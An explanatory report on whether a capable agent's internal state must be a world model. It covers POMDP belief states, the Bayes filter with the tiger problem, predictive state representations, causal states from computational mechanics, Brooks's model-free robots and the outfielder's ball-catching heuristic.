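# Must a Reasoning Agent's Internal State Be a World Model?

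## What counts as an internal state and what counts as a world model

In artificial intelligence and control theory, an agent is anything that receives signals from an environment and acts on it. People, robots, worms and trading programs are all agents. Most agents have an internal state, which is whatever they carry from one moment to the next, such as a memory of past events, a count, a map or the activations of a neural network. A world model is, loosely, an internal stand-in for the environment that the agent can consult instead of the environment. Whether a capable agent's internal state must be or contain a world model is an old question, and much of the disagreement arises because both terms are loosely defined.

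Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* quotes a classic statement of each answer to the report's question. The Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik argued in 1943 that an organism with a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head can try out alternatives, choose the best and so react more safely and competently. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that explicit representations "simply get in the way".

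### The loop of agent and environment

Time runs in steps. At each step the agent is in some state x and takes an action a; the environment changes; a new observation o′ arrives; and the agent moves to a new state x′. Two rules describe the agent completely:

a = π(x)

x′ = U(x, a, o′)

π is the policy, which picks the action, and U is the update rule. Neither line restricts x, which could be a single number or a list of everything that has ever happened. In *A Mathematical Characterization of Minimally Sufficient Robot Brains*, Sakcak, Timperi and colleagues (2023) write the same loop as two coupled systems, an internal one (the "robot brain") and an external one (the robot's body and its surroundings), each with its own states and transition function. (They use x for the external state, but here x is the agent's internal state.) They ask how small the internal system can be without making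 the task impossible. Robots typically navigate by estimating their position and orientation, but Sakcak and colleagues point out that a simpler summary of the sensor readings could be enough for some tasks.

*Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents* (David Poole and Alan Mackworth, 2023 edition, section *Agents and Environments*) describes a household program that buys toilet paper. The program orders 48 rolls when the price is below 90% of its 20-day average and the household has fewer than 60 rolls left. If that condition isn't met, it orders 12 when fewer than 12 are left and otherwise orders none. To follow this rule exactly, the program has to store 20 prices. A simpler version stores a single number, ave, and replaces it each day with ave + (new − ave)/20, where "new" is the day's price. This gives more weight to recent prices and only approximates the 20-day average,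 but the program's whole memory is now one real number. That number could be considered a representation of the market, as an estimate of the normal price, or it could be considered just a running sum that happens to be useful for shopping.

For the environment's side of the loop the standard description is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it as a tuple (S, A, T, R, Ω, O):

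- S is the set of states the environment can be in, which the agent does not see directly;
- A is the set of actions;
- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the environment ends up in state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s;
- R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward for taking a in s;
- Ω is the set of possible observations;
- O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′.

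"Markov" means that the present state and action determine the probabilities of what comes next, so earlier history adds no information once s is known. The agent's task is to maximize the expected sum of rewards, usually with a discount factor γ below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. If every observation revealed s in full, the agent would face an ordinary Markov decision process. When the environment's workings are fixed and known, such a process always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state and needs no memory. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that an agent in an unfamiliar environment can benefit from its history even when it sees the full state, because past transitions are evidence about how the environment works.

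The tuple describes an environment and a goal, but not the agent's internals. When s is hidden, the agent has to choose what to do using only its history of observations and actions. This history grows at every step, so an agent with limited memory has to keep a summary x of it.

Textbooks use the term "belief state" for different kinds of summary, and the difference matters more than most differences in terminology. For Poole and Mackworth, the belief state is everything the agent has remembered. Their examples include a counter that marks the agent's place in a fixed list of instructions, the spot where a delivery robot left a parcel while it went for a key, a table of how good each action is in each state, and the agent's goals. Planning theory uses the term far more narrowly. Kaelbling and colleagues split the agent into a state estimator and a policy, and the belief state that passes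 between them is a probability distribution over S. In their example, a robot in an office building may be almost sure that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, and a single best guess would omit the uncertainty about which floor. In Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, where the relevant chapter is *Making Complex Decisions*, the belief state starts as the set of states the agent might be in and becomes a distribution once probabilities are introduced. Poole and Mackworth also narrow the term when they reach POMDPs. *Decision Processes*, from an earlier edition of their book, presents the distribution as one option for what to remember and the entire history as another, both being special cases of a search over all possible controllers.

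In the broad usage, "every agent with a memory has a belief state" is true by definition. In the narrow usage it is a strong claim, and the two are easily confused. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, sets out a POMDP and concludes that competent behaviour "requires an internal belief over possible states". That does not follow from the definition of a POMDP. Kaelbling and colleagues are more careful. They call the distribution "our choice" and defend it as sufficient, since an agent that has the correct distribution (which Bayes' rule computes from T and O) could not raise its expected reward by knowing anything more about its past. Their argument leaves open whether something less would also be enough for optimal action. Here, "agent state" will mean whatever the agent carries from one step to the next and bases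 its actions on, and "belief state" will mean only the probability distribution.

In the agent that Kaelbling and colleagues describe, the belief state changes at every step, while the transition function T and the observation function O stay fixed inside the update rule. The agent therefore uses a full model of how the environment works, but its internal state x contains only a probability distribution over the environment's possible current states. So an agent can contain a world model without its internal state being one.

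### Four things called a world model

"World model" is less clearly defined than "internal state". Zhu calls its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous", and the Shanghai team finds no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict. Poole and Mackworth, in *Acting with Reasoning*, define a model of a world as a representation of its state at a particular time "and/or" its dynamics, so a representation of either one alone qualifies. The term is used for at least four different things, which can be distinguished using the example of a robot vacuum cleaner.

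A simple robot vacuum drives straight, turns by a random angle when it hits something, and also turns if it has gone 200 moves without a bump. Its agent state is the number of moves since the last bump. It has no floor plan and makes no predictions, but given enough time it will clean most of an ordinary room.

A world model can mean a representation of the present state. *What Does It Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) defines this formally, using a robot vacuum as an example. The world w produces a camera image α(w), and the first part of the network turns the image into internal activations f₁(α(w)). Let φ(w) be a simplified description of the world, such as the robot's place on a floor plan. The activations contain a world model if some function g recovers that description from them, so that g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w). Both g and φ must come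 from a class of simple functions fixed in advance (g is often linear), because the definition would be trivial to meet if g were unrestricted. Li and colleagues deliberately leave out the effects of actions. A vacuum can therefore meet their definition by locating itself on the plan from each new image and looking up a motion for that location in a fixed table, without computing where the motion will lead.

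A *transition model* is the usual meaning of "world model" in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from reward. *OpenWorldLib* (2026) gives the customary definition as three probability distributions: the next state given the present state and action, the observation given the state, and the reward given the state and action. The first of these is T. A looser term, *predictive world model*, covers anything that suffices to predict future states or observations under candidate actions, whether or not it uses T. A robot vacuum with a transition model can compare routes before it drives them. If someone carries it into a dark room, the transition model is as good as before, but the vacuum loses its estimate of the present state, including where it is.

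*A causal model.* Suppose the vacuum's records show that crumbs tend to appear on the kitchen floor within an hour of the kitchen light going on. A transition model fitted to those records will predict crumbs whenever the light goes on, and on most evenings it will be right. But cooking causes both. If a visitor flips the switch and leaves, the model will wrongly predict crumbs. A causal model has an arrow from cooking to the light, another from cooking to the crumbs, and none from the light to the crumbs, so it doesn't predict crumbs from the visitor's flip of the switch. It covers the effects of outside interventions on the environment's variables, while the vacuum's transition model covered only the effects of the vacuum's own moves. Structural causal models, which write each arrow as an equation, can also be used to answer counterfactual questions. Li and colleagues regard a causal model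 as "a very strong meaning" for the term "world model" and want a definition that weaker cases can also satisfy.

A *generative simulator* produces observations, typically as video and often in response to actions. The causal model of the kitchen might have five variables and no pictures, so it could not produce the camera's view of the floor at six o'clock. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) reports that in computer vision "world model" often means a generative simulator.

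These do not form a hierarchy with the simulator at the top. A generator trained on footage from vacuums might render a chair convincingly but leave it out when the camera turns away and back. The Shanghai team argues more generally that a generator can produce strikingly realistic futures and still be unreliable for control if it fails to preserve hidden state, causal structure or the meaning of an intervention. *WorldFoundry* (2026) accordingly distinguishes generative models that synthesise observations from ones that simulate a world, and treats inferring the present state, predicting transitions and responding to actions as separate functions.

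According to *Agentic World Modeling*, this confusion prevents researchers from comparing progress across fields, because vision researchers judge a world model by the fidelity of its frames while reinforcement-learning researchers judge one by whether it improves task performance. Li and colleagues note that the networks David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber named "world models", in a 2018 paper that did much to revive the phrase, do not necessarily contain a world model under their own definition.

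### Stored, recoverable, attributed

Even if we define "world model" as, for example, a transition model, "this vacuum has a transition model" can mean three different things, each of which needs a different kind of evidence.

The claim may be that the model is *stored*, meaning that some part of the agent's memory, weights or activations encodes T and the agent's behaviour depends on that part. Testing this requires examining the agent's internals. Researchers train a simple readout, or probe, on a network's activations, then alter the activations and check whether the behaviour changes to match. Li and colleagues also require that an equally simple function cannot read the same information off the raw input. If one can, the probe has found a fact about the data, and the network may have contributed nothing. Good performance is not enough evidence of a stored model. Li and colleagues give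 the example of a program that predicts the next board in tic-tac-toe perfectly from a table of move sequences, and they think it unhelpful to say that this program has a model of the game. Quanta Magazine reports a larger case, in which researchers at Harvard and MIT trained a language model that gave nearly perfect directions between points in Manhattan without a coherent map of the streets. Its performance collapsed when they blocked 1% of the streets.

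Or the claim may be that a model is *recoverable* from what the agent does. Suppose there is a rug between the vacuum and its dock. Crossing it takes four successful moves, and each attempt succeeds with probability p, so a crossing takes 4/p attempts on average. Going round it always takes d moves, and an observer can change d by moving the furniture. The vacuum goes round when d is 5 and crosses when d is 6. If it always takes the route with the fewest expected moves, 4/p must lie between 5 and 6, so p must lie between about 0.67 and 0.8. The observer has inferred part of the transition model without looking inside the vacuum. But the vacuum may contain only a line of code, "cross if d is at least 6", which an engineer chose by testing.

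The threshold carries information about p, but the vacuum cannot use it to predict how long the crossing will take or to plan a route over a rug twice as wide, and these are the uses that make a model worth having. One could still argue that the threshold is p in another form, but the observer supplied both the calculation that turned the threshold into a probability and the assumption that the vacuum picks the quicker route.

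*General agents need world models* (2025) gives a general method for this kind of recovery. Its algorithm takes the policy of an agent whose regret (how far it falls short of the best possible performance) is bounded over a wide range of goals, and returns an approximation of the environment's transition function. According to the abstract, such an agent "must have learned" a predictive model. The algorithm directly shows only that a model can be recovered from the policy, and it takes a further argument to show that the agent stores one. A stored model also may not be recoverable from behaviour. If a robot vacuum has a perfect transition model but a policy of never leaving its dock, an observer who sees only its behaviour can't recover any of the model.

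The weakest claim is that an observer can *attribute* a model to the agent, by describing its states as beliefs that change in a consistent way. Zhu's remark that even a policy can be "viewed as implicitly containing a model of the world" is a claim of this kind. For example, when the vacuum that counts moves since its last bump travels down a corridor so long that the far wall does not matter, an observer may read a count of n as the belief "the last wall is n cells behind". Every move adds one to the count and one cell to the believed distance, so the reading is consistent. Another observer, who assumes that the wheels slip on one move in ten, can just as consistently read the same count as a distribution over distances with mean 0.9n. The two readings describe the same machine and differ only in what the observer assumes about the wheels, so the success of either cannot show that the vacuum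 stores a belief about distance, let alone which one. Recovery requires more than attribution, because the behaviour and the stated assumptions together must narrow down the answer. A vacuum that crossed the rug at d = 5, for instance, would have ruled out every p below 0.8.

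## Belief states and predictive states

The belief state is the best-known summary an agent can keep of its history when it cannot see the environment's state. The transition probabilities T and the observation probabilities O determine the correct update to the belief state after each action and observation.

### The Bayes filter

Engineers call the revision rule the Bayes filter. Let b(s) be the probability that the agent gives to state s before it takes action a and receives observation o. Kaelbling and colleagues derive the new belief b′ from Bayes' rule:

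b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum over s gives the total probability that the environment moved to s′ from any earlier state. The factor O(s′, a, o) weights that probability by how likely the observation is in s′. Dividing by the denominator, the overall probability of the observation, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the rule with a corridor of four squares. The third square is the goal and the other three look identical. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the robot west, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. The robot starts with a belief of one third in each ordinary square. If it moves east and doesn't see the goal, its beliefs in the four squares become 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. If it moves east again and still doesn't see the goal, they become 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74. The robot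 has seen nothing distinctive, but it is now fairly confident that it is at the east end, because if it had started in either of the western squares, it would probably have reached the goal within two moves.

Their other example, the tiger problem, has become standard. An agent faces two closed doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a reward. Opening the reward door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives a penalty of 100. The agent can also listen, which carries a penalty of 1 and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the tiger moves behind one of the two doors at random and the game continues.

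Let b be the probability that the tiger is on the left. Listening does not move the tiger, so after a growl from the left the formula reduces to

b′ = 0.85b / (0.85b + 0.15(1 − b))

An agent whose belief in "left" starts at 0.5 raises it to 0.85 after one growl from the left and to about 0.97 after a second. If the second growl comes from the right, the belief returns to 0.5. Each growl from the left multiplies the odds of "left" by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, and each growl from the right divides them by the same number. The belief therefore depends only on how many more growls have come from the left than from the right since the agent last opened a door.

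Opening the right-hand door has an expected payoff of 10b − 100(1 − b), or 110b − 100. If the agent has one action left, opening this door is better than listening, which gives −1, only if b is above 0.9. Opening it would lose 6.5 on average after a single growl, when b is 0.85, but would gain about 6.7 after two matching growls, when b is 0.97.

### Why the belief is enough

A summary of data is a sufficient statistic for some purpose if the full data would add nothing for that purpose. The belief state is a sufficient statistic for optimal control, a result that Kaelbling and colleagues take from earlier work in operations research by Karl Johan Åström and Edward Sondik. (According to a software guide on R-universe, Åström described the general framework in 1965.)

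The argument is short if the agent has a fixed number of steps left. A plan for those steps is a tree: take this action, then this one if the observation is o₁ and that one if it is o₂, and so on. For each state s that the environment might be in now, a plan p has an expected total reward V_p(s). Because the environment is Markov, this number depends on s and on nothing earlier. The agent doesn't know s, so the plan is worth

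V_p(b) = Σₛ b(s) V_p(s)

This expression depends on the history only through b. Any two histories that lead to the same belief therefore give every plan the same value, so the same plan is best after both. The result extends to an infinite horizon when the discount factor is below 1, because long finite plans can approximate an infinite horizon as closely as one likes.

When there are two states, each plan's value is a straight line in b. With one action left in the tiger problem, the lines are −1 for listening, 110b − 100 for opening the right-hand door and 10 − 110b for opening the left-hand door. The best achievable value at each b is the highest of the three, which is high near 0 and 1 and low in the middle. Kaelbling and colleagues show that the best value is convex in every such problem, meaning that it never bulges upward. This is why it can be worth accepting a lower immediate reward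 to gain information. On average, hearing a growl moves b closer to 0 or 1, where the agent can act better.

One can also treat the belief itself as the state of a new decision process. The agent observes this state perfectly, and its reward for action a is Σₛ b(s)R(s, a). Kaelbling and colleagues admit that this looks strange, since the agent appears to earn reward merely for believing that it is in a good state. They answer that a belief computed from the correct T and O matches the true probabilities, so this reward equals the true expected reward. That may not hold if the model is wrong. An agent that took its hearing to be 95% accurate would reach a belief of 0.95 after one growl. With one action left, it would open a door, expecting to gain 4.5, but would lose 6.5 on average.

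As Nayebi (2026) notes in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, the classical results construct an optimal controller from belief states but leave open whether every optimal controller needs them.

A belief state can contain more than an agent needs. Suppose the tiger is either young or old, and the pitch of its growl is evidence of its age. There are now four hidden states, and the Bayes filter tracks a probability for each. But the tiger's age affects neither the payoffs nor the accuracy of the agent's hearing, so an agent that ignores pitch does just as well. The belief state is sufficient for every reward function on those four states, but an agent with one task doesn't need that generality. In some problems, a few memory states are enough. Proofs that some predictive memory is necessary require further assumptions about the range of tasks on which the agent does well.

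### The estimate and the rule that updates it

A belief of 0.97 is an estimate of where the tiger is now. The observation function O specifies how accurate hearing is, and the transition function T specifies what opening a door does, so agents with the same belief can disagree about both.

Suppose Ana and Ben play the game. Ana knows that the tiger moves at random after every opening, but Ben thinks it stays where it is. Each has heard two growls from the left, so each assigns a probability of 0.97 to the tiger being on the left. Each has two actions left.

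If Ana opens the right-hand door now, she expects to gain 6.7. She will then be back at 0.5 with one action left, and the best she can do is listen, so this plan is worth 5.7. She expects 6.6 from listening first and opening the door only if the growl comes from the left again, so she listens. Ben plans to open the right-hand door twice and expects to gain 13.4, but his second opening is a blind guess worth −45, so his plan is worth about −38.

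Ana and Ben agree completely about the present but act differently because their transition models differ. A researcher who decoded 0.97 from both their heads would learn that each has an estimate of the tiger's position, but not whether either has a model of what opening a door does, let alone which model. Evidence for a belief state is therefore not, by itself, evidence for a transition model.

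However, part of an agent's rule can become part of its estimate. Suppose an agent doesn't know whether its hearing is 85% or 65% accurate and considers both equally likely. It can treat the accuracy as another hidden feature of the environment, one that never changes, which again gives four hidden states: tiger left or right, hearing good or poor. After two matching growls, the Bayes filter gives a probability of 0.58 that the hearing is good, since good hearing produces matching growls more often. The probability that the tiger is on the indicated side is 0.89, just short of what the agent would need to open a door with its last action. The belief state now includes information about how the environment works, but part of the model stays in the rule, such as the effect of opening a door and the assumption that the accuracy is either 85% or 65%.

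### Does a correct update rule contain the model?

A programmer who writes T and O into the update rule knows that the agent contains them, but many agents learn their update rule through training. A recurrent neural network carries a vector of activations from step to step, and training adjusts the weights that compute the new vector from the old one, the action and the observation. Suppose someone trains such a network on the tiger problem, and a simple readout recovers the exact belief from its activations after every possible sequence of events. Does the network contain a model of the game?

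There is a good case for calling the network a model of the system. *Predictive State Representations* (Singh, James and Rudary, 2012) defines a model as something that can generate the correct probability of every possible future after every possible past. In this account, most models consist of a state, its starting value, and parameters and an update function that change the state as events come in. The parameters don't have to look like T and O. If the network also gives the right probability for each next observation, it meets this definition.

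Correct belief updates also reveal much about the environment. Let p be the probability of hearing a growl on the left when the tiger is on the left, and q the probability of hearing it there when the tiger is on the right. An observer who sees the belief change can calculate that a growl from the left multiplies the odds that the tiger is on the left by 17/3, and a growl from the right multiplies them by 3/17. So p/q = 17/3 and (1 − p)/(1 − q) = 3/17, and the only solution is p = 0.85 and q = 0.15. If the accuracy of hearing follows from how the network updates its beliefs, it seems odd to say the network lacks that information.

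The first argument that an agent's internal state need not be a world model is that an agent can track beliefs perfectly without being able to predict every observation. In the full statement of the tiger problem, opening a door also produces a growl, which comes from the left or the right with probability 0.5 each and carries no information. Suppose instead that these growls came from the left nine times out of ten, wherever the tiger was. The correct belief after opening a door would still be 0.5, because the growl's frequency cancels when the belief update formula divides by Pr(o | a, b). A network could therefore track beliefs without error and still be unable to predict that growl.

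A second objection is more damaging. A counter could replace the network, adding 1 for a growl from the left, subtracting 1 for a growl from the right and returning to zero when a door opens. The count n carries exactly the same information as the belief b, because b = 17ⁿ/(17ⁿ + 3ⁿ). If hearing were 65% accurate instead of 85%, the same counter would still carry exactly the same information as the belief, because b would equal 13ⁿ/(13ⁿ + 7ⁿ). The counter's rule is correct for every accuracy above one half, so it cannot contain the number 0.85, which appears only in the formula that turns the count into a probability.

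Whether the agent has an observation model thus depends on where that formula is used. If the network itself converts its activations into probabilities and bets or plans with them, then the accuracy of hearing is somewhere in its weights. If only a researcher's fitted readout does the conversion, the accuracy may belong to the readout. Researchers who find belief-like patterns in a transformer's activations face the same question.

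The yes and no answers are therefore about different things. A network that gives the right probabilities for observations under any sequence of actions is a predictive world model, whatever its weights look like. But correct predictions don't establish that the network holds T and O as parts that one could find and change separately. The difference matters when T changes. If the tiger stops moving, someone who keeps T in a table needs to correct a few entries, while a network may have no single place to make the correction.

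### Predictive state representations

So far the agent's summary has been a distribution over hidden states. Hidden states are part of a theory about the environment, and no agent observes them. In *Predictive Representations of State*, Littman, Sutton and Singh (2002) proposed instead to build the summary entirely from predictions about things the agent can observe.

The basic unit of a predictive state representation (PSR) is the test, a sequence of actions and observations a₁o₁a₂o₂…aₖoₖ. The probability of a test after a history h is the probability that its observations occur, in order, if the agent takes its actions. A PSR lists the probabilities of a few chosen tests, from which one can calculate the probability of every other test.

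In the tiger problem, let ℓ be the probability of the test "listen, hear left". If the tiger is on the left, which has probability b, the test succeeds with probability 0.85, and otherwise with probability 0.15. So

ℓ = 0.85b + 0.15(1 − b) = 0.15 + 0.7b

A belief of 0.5 corresponds to ℓ = 0.5, a belief of 0.85 to ℓ = 0.745 and a belief of 0.97 to ℓ ≈ 0.83. Solving the equation for b gives b = (ℓ − 0.15)/0.7, so an agent that stores ℓ has the same information as one that stores b.

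An agent can update ℓ without calculating b at all. Littman and colleagues use the fact that the probability of a test t, after the agent has done a and observed o, is the earlier probability of the longer test "a, o, then t" divided by the earlier probability of "a, o". For two growls from the left in a row, the probability works out as ℓ − 0.1275. After a growl from the left the new value is therefore

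ℓ′ = (ℓ − 0.1275)/ℓ

which takes 0.5 to 0.745 and 0.745 to 0.83. The formula does not mention a tiger or a position. Someone who had never heard of the tiger could estimate the constant from the sounds alone, by recording how often one growl from the left follows another when the agent has just opened a door and then listens twice.

Littman and colleagues focus on linear PSRs, where the probability of every test is a weighted sum of the stored probabilities. They prove that a linear PSR never needs more tests than the smallest POMDP of the same environment has states. In outline, if there are n hidden states, each test has a list of n success probabilities, one for each possible starting state. At most n of these lists can be linearly independent, and every other test's list is a weighted sum of those. Averaging the lists over the belief state preserves the weighted sum. The tiger problem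 has two hidden states, and its linear PSR uses two tests, "listen, hear left" and "listen, hear right".

Singh and colleagues started instead from the predictions. They define a system as an infinite table with a row for every history and a column for every test. Each entry is the probability of that test after that history, and a model is anything that generates the table. The rank of the table is the number of linearly independent columns, and linear PSRs with k tests can represent exactly the systems whose table has rank k. Finite POMDPs cannot represent all of these systems. Singh and colleagues cite one, found by Herbert Jaeger, whose table has rank 3 but which no model with finitely many hidden states can reproduce. PSRs can represent it because their weights can be negative, unlike the probabilities in a POMDP. The 2009 paper *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State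 Representations* describes finite POMDPs as a proper subset of PSRs.

Jaeger's example is relevant to the claim that a good predictor must carry a belief state. Three numbers are enough to predict everything in that environment, but there is no finite set of hidden states that they could be beliefs about.

A simpler example in Littman and colleagues has five positions in a row. The action "float" moves the system one step left or right at random, and "reset" takes it to the right-hand end. The agent observes 1 if it resets when the system is already at the right-hand end, and 0 otherwise. Immediately after a reset, another reset gives a 1 with certainty. The probability drops to 0.5 after one or two floats and 0.375 after three or four, and it keeps falling towards 0.2. No fixed window of recent events is enough for exact prediction, because the last reset may have been arbitrarily long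 ago. A belief state tracks five probabilities, one for each position. But two test probabilities are also a sufficient summary: the chance of a 1 from resetting now, and the chance of a 1 from floating once and then resetting. Updating these two numbers requires a nonlinear rule, and the linear version needs five tests.

PSRs remove hidden states from the summary but still keep the summary separate from the rule that updates it. Ana and Ben, who share a belief of 0.97, also share the value ℓ = 0.83. They still disagree about the probability of hearing the tiger on the left if they first open the right-hand door and then listen. Ana puts it at 0.5 and Ben at 0.83. If their summaries contained the probabilities of all possible tests, they could not have the same summary and disagree about anything observable, and the state would be a complete predictive model. That list would be infinite,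 so a PSR stores a few probabilities and computes the rest using the weights in the update rule. The 2009 paper treats finding a good set of tests (discovery) and estimating the weights (learning) as separate problems in building a PSR.

Littman and colleagues hoped that predictive states would be easier to learn than hidden ones, because each number in a predictive state corresponds to something an agent can try out and count. They left it to later work to demonstrate this.

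### Causal states

One can also define a predictive summary without choosing any tests. Computational mechanics, a theory of pattern and prediction in random processes, does this by grouping histories. In *Computational Mechanics*, Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield define two histories as equivalent if every possible continuation has the same probability after both. The resulting groups are the causal states of the process. A sequence of fair coin tosses has one causal state, since no history helps predict the next toss. A sequence that repeats every p steps has p causal states, one for each point in the cycle.

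That definition covers processes that run without any input. For an environment that responds to actions, Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, use the corresponding condition: h and h′ belong to the same causal state if

Pr(future observations | future actions, h) = Pr(future observations | future actions, h′)

for every sequence of future actions. They describe this as an idealised PSR that uses all tests at once. The causal states and the probabilities of moving between them form what the field calls an ε-transducer, or an ε-machine when there are no actions. The current causal state, together with the latest action and observation, always determines the next one, so an agent can use causal states as its internal state.

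In the tiger problem there is one causal state for each value of n, the number of growls from the left minus the number from the right. The causal state, the belief b and the test probability ℓ are different labels for the same groups of histories. This is true only in simple problems. In general, a belief state can separate histories that a causal state groups together, because a POMDP may include hidden details that never affect an observation. *AI in a vat* (2025) shows that merging the states that behave alike in any world model whose states are sufficient for prediction produces the ε-transducer. Two engineers may therefore invent different hidden states for the same environment and get different belief states, but these reduce to the same causal states.

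The merging can discard something that the agent needs. Suppose the tiger tends to fall asleep if nobody opens a door for a while, and a sleeping tiger growls just as before but does no harm. A belief state includes the probability that the tiger is asleep, but the causal state does not, because no observation depends on it. An agent that wants to avoid losing 100 should still keep track of that probability. A summary that is sufficient for predicting observations is therefore not always sufficient for control. Littman and colleagues considered only prediction, without rewards. The usual remedy is to predict the reward too.

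The word "causal" is misleading here. *Computational Mechanics* states that causality enters the theory "only in an extremely weak sense", which it attributes to David Hume: events of one kind regularly follow events of another. In the kitchen example, cooking leads both to the light going on and to crumbs on the floor. Crumbs are more probable after a history in which the light has just gone on than after one in which it hasn't, so the two histories are in different causal states. Yet switching on the light has no effect on the crumbs. *Causal blankets* (2020) states that causal states are guaranteed to support counterfactual conclusions only if the system is fully observed, and that otherwise they are causal only in the sense that they help with prediction.

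*Visual Causal Feature Learning* (2014) compares the two ways of grouping for images, which can be grouped by the observed probability of some behaviour given the image, or by the probability of that behaviour if someone intervenes to present the image. In almost all cases, the second grouping merges classes of the first and never splits them. The kitchen light fits this pattern, since the observational grouping separates "on" from "off" and the interventional one does not. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) connects causal states to causal variables, but only under added assumptions, including that each of the agent's actions intervenes on some subset of the environment's underlying variables.

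*Computational Mechanics* proves that causal states predict as well as the entire history does. They are also minimal, meaning that they have the lowest entropy of all groupings of histories that predict equally well. Any other such grouping must separate all the histories that the causal states separate, because merging histories with different futures would make the predictions less accurate, and it may make extra distinctions. One can therefore always calculate the causal state from the other grouping. Entropy here is the average number of bits needed to record the current state, which is 0 for the coin and log₂ p for the repeating sequence. *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) uses the same measure of how much information the states store.

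This result shows that an agent that predicts every observation perfectly, after every history and for every sequence of actions, must carry at least the causal state in some form. But the conditions are demanding, because the agent has to predict futures of every length, which *Computational Mechanics* calls "the hardest job". In the float and reset example, the prediction for an immediate reset is the same whether there have been one or two floats since the last reset. An agent that only predicts one step ahead could treat these two histories alike at that point, but they belong to different causal states because the predictions differ after one more float.

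Minimality also applies only to predictors, not to generators. A program that simulates the tiger game has to store only one bit, which door the tiger is behind. An agent that predicts growls from past growls needs infinitely many states, one for each value of n, the number of growls heard from the left minus the number heard from the right.

The last condition is that the agent must be ready for any sequence of actions. Baltieri and colleagues show how much this matters using an environment with a single hidden bit. One action resets the bit at random and the other holds it fixed. After each action, the agent gets a noisy reading of the bit. Evidence builds up for as long as the agent keeps holding, so the environment has infinitely many causal states. They then connect the environment to a controller with three memory states that holds once or twice after each reset and then resets again.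 The combined process has only five causal states, because long runs of holding never occur.

A network trained on records of that controller could predict them perfectly with five internal states. It would have learned how the environment behaves under only one way of acting, so it could fail to predict what would happen after ten holds in a row.

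## Agents that act well without tracking or predicting the world

Few agents have to predict every observation after every sequence of actions. Many tasks require only a small part of the information a full predictor would store, and some successful machines store almost nothing.

### Brooks's robots

By 1990, Rodney Brooks and his group at MIT had built a family of mobile robots, most of which had no central description of their surroundings. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) argues that the world is its own best model because it is always up to date and contains every detail there is to know. A robot therefore has little reason to keep a copy, as long as it senses the world "appropriately and often enough".

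The robots' programs consist of layers, each connecting sensors to motors through a few simple machines. A higher layer can briefly override a lower one. In the robot Allen, the bottom layer treats every sonar echo as a push away from the detected object, adds up the pushes and drives in the resulting direction. The next layer picks a random heading about every ten seconds, and the top layer heads for distant places. Two toy cars, Tom and Jerry, ran a three-layer program on a single chip with 256 logic gates. The cars chased moving objects without hitting them, because one layer drove towards whatever moved and another stopped the car when something was too close.

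Herbert, a robot with a harder task, wandered into people's offices and took empty soda cans from their desks. Its modules did not communicate with each other. One module found a can and turned the robot until the arm was in front of the can, but sent no message to the arm. The arm's modules monitored the wheels and began to search when the wheels stopped. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. If a person put a can in the hand, the fingers closed and the arm retracted, as if the robot had found the can itself. Brooks considers it an advantage that Herbert did not predict what would happen next, because it could then respond easily when circumstances changed.

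These robots do have agent states. The smallest, Squirt, hides in the dark until it detects a sharp noise followed by a few minutes of silence, and then drives towards where the noise came from. It has to store the direction of the noise, but it does not use that record to estimate what is there now or to predict what it will find.

However, a robot can sense only what is within range of its sensors, and it cannot sense what would follow from an action it has not taken. Another of Brooks's robots, Toto, used a map to reach places it could not sense from where it stood. Whenever Toto detected a new landmark, one of its modules was assigned to that place and formed links to the modules for neighbouring places. To find a route, Toto spread a signal through these links from the goal. The group later added expectations about which landmark should come next, which allowed Toto to recover after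 getting lost. Toto therefore had an estimate of where it was and a means of planning routes, although no single data structure contained the map.

So Brooks objected mainly to central, symbolic descriptions, and less to internal models in general. The historical review *Intelligence without Representation* quotes his later remark that critics often attacked his earlier paper of the same name for advocating "absolutely no representation". His robots show that a machine can avoid obstacles and collect cans without a world model, but Toto's task was harder in a way that makes a model useful.

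### Catching a ball

A baseball outfielder has about three seconds to reach a fly ball. The fielder might predict the landing point from an internal model of the ball's flight and run there. Seville Chapman proposed a simpler method in 1968, now called optical acceleration cancellation and described in *Paradoxical popups* (2008). The fielder runs so that tan α increases at a constant rate, where α is the angle between the ground and the fielder's line of sight to the ball.

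It is easy to show why this works when the ball comes straight towards the fielder and air resistance is negligible. If the ball lands after T seconds, its height at time t is ½g·t(T − t), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the fielder keeps tan α equal to ct for some constant c, the horizontal distance between fielder and ball is the height divided by tan α:

distance = ½g·t(T − t) / ct = g(T − t) / 2c

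The distance falls to zero at t = T, so the fielder meets the ball as it lands, whatever the value of c.

Suppose the ball lands 15 m from the bat after 3 seconds, and the fielder starts 21 m from the bat. With g rounded to 10 m/s², tan α, where α is the ball's angle above the horizontal as the fielder sees it, starts to rise at 0.71 per second. If the fielder stands still, tan α is only 0.63 after one second and 0.91 after two. This slowing means the ball will land in front of the fielder. By running forward at 2 m per second, the fielder keeps tan α rising steadily, to 0.71 and then 1.43, and covers the 6 m to the landing point as the ball arrives. The fielder needs to remember only the rate, and never calculates the landing point. A gust of wind changes the angle, and the fielder can correct for it without knowing anything about wind.

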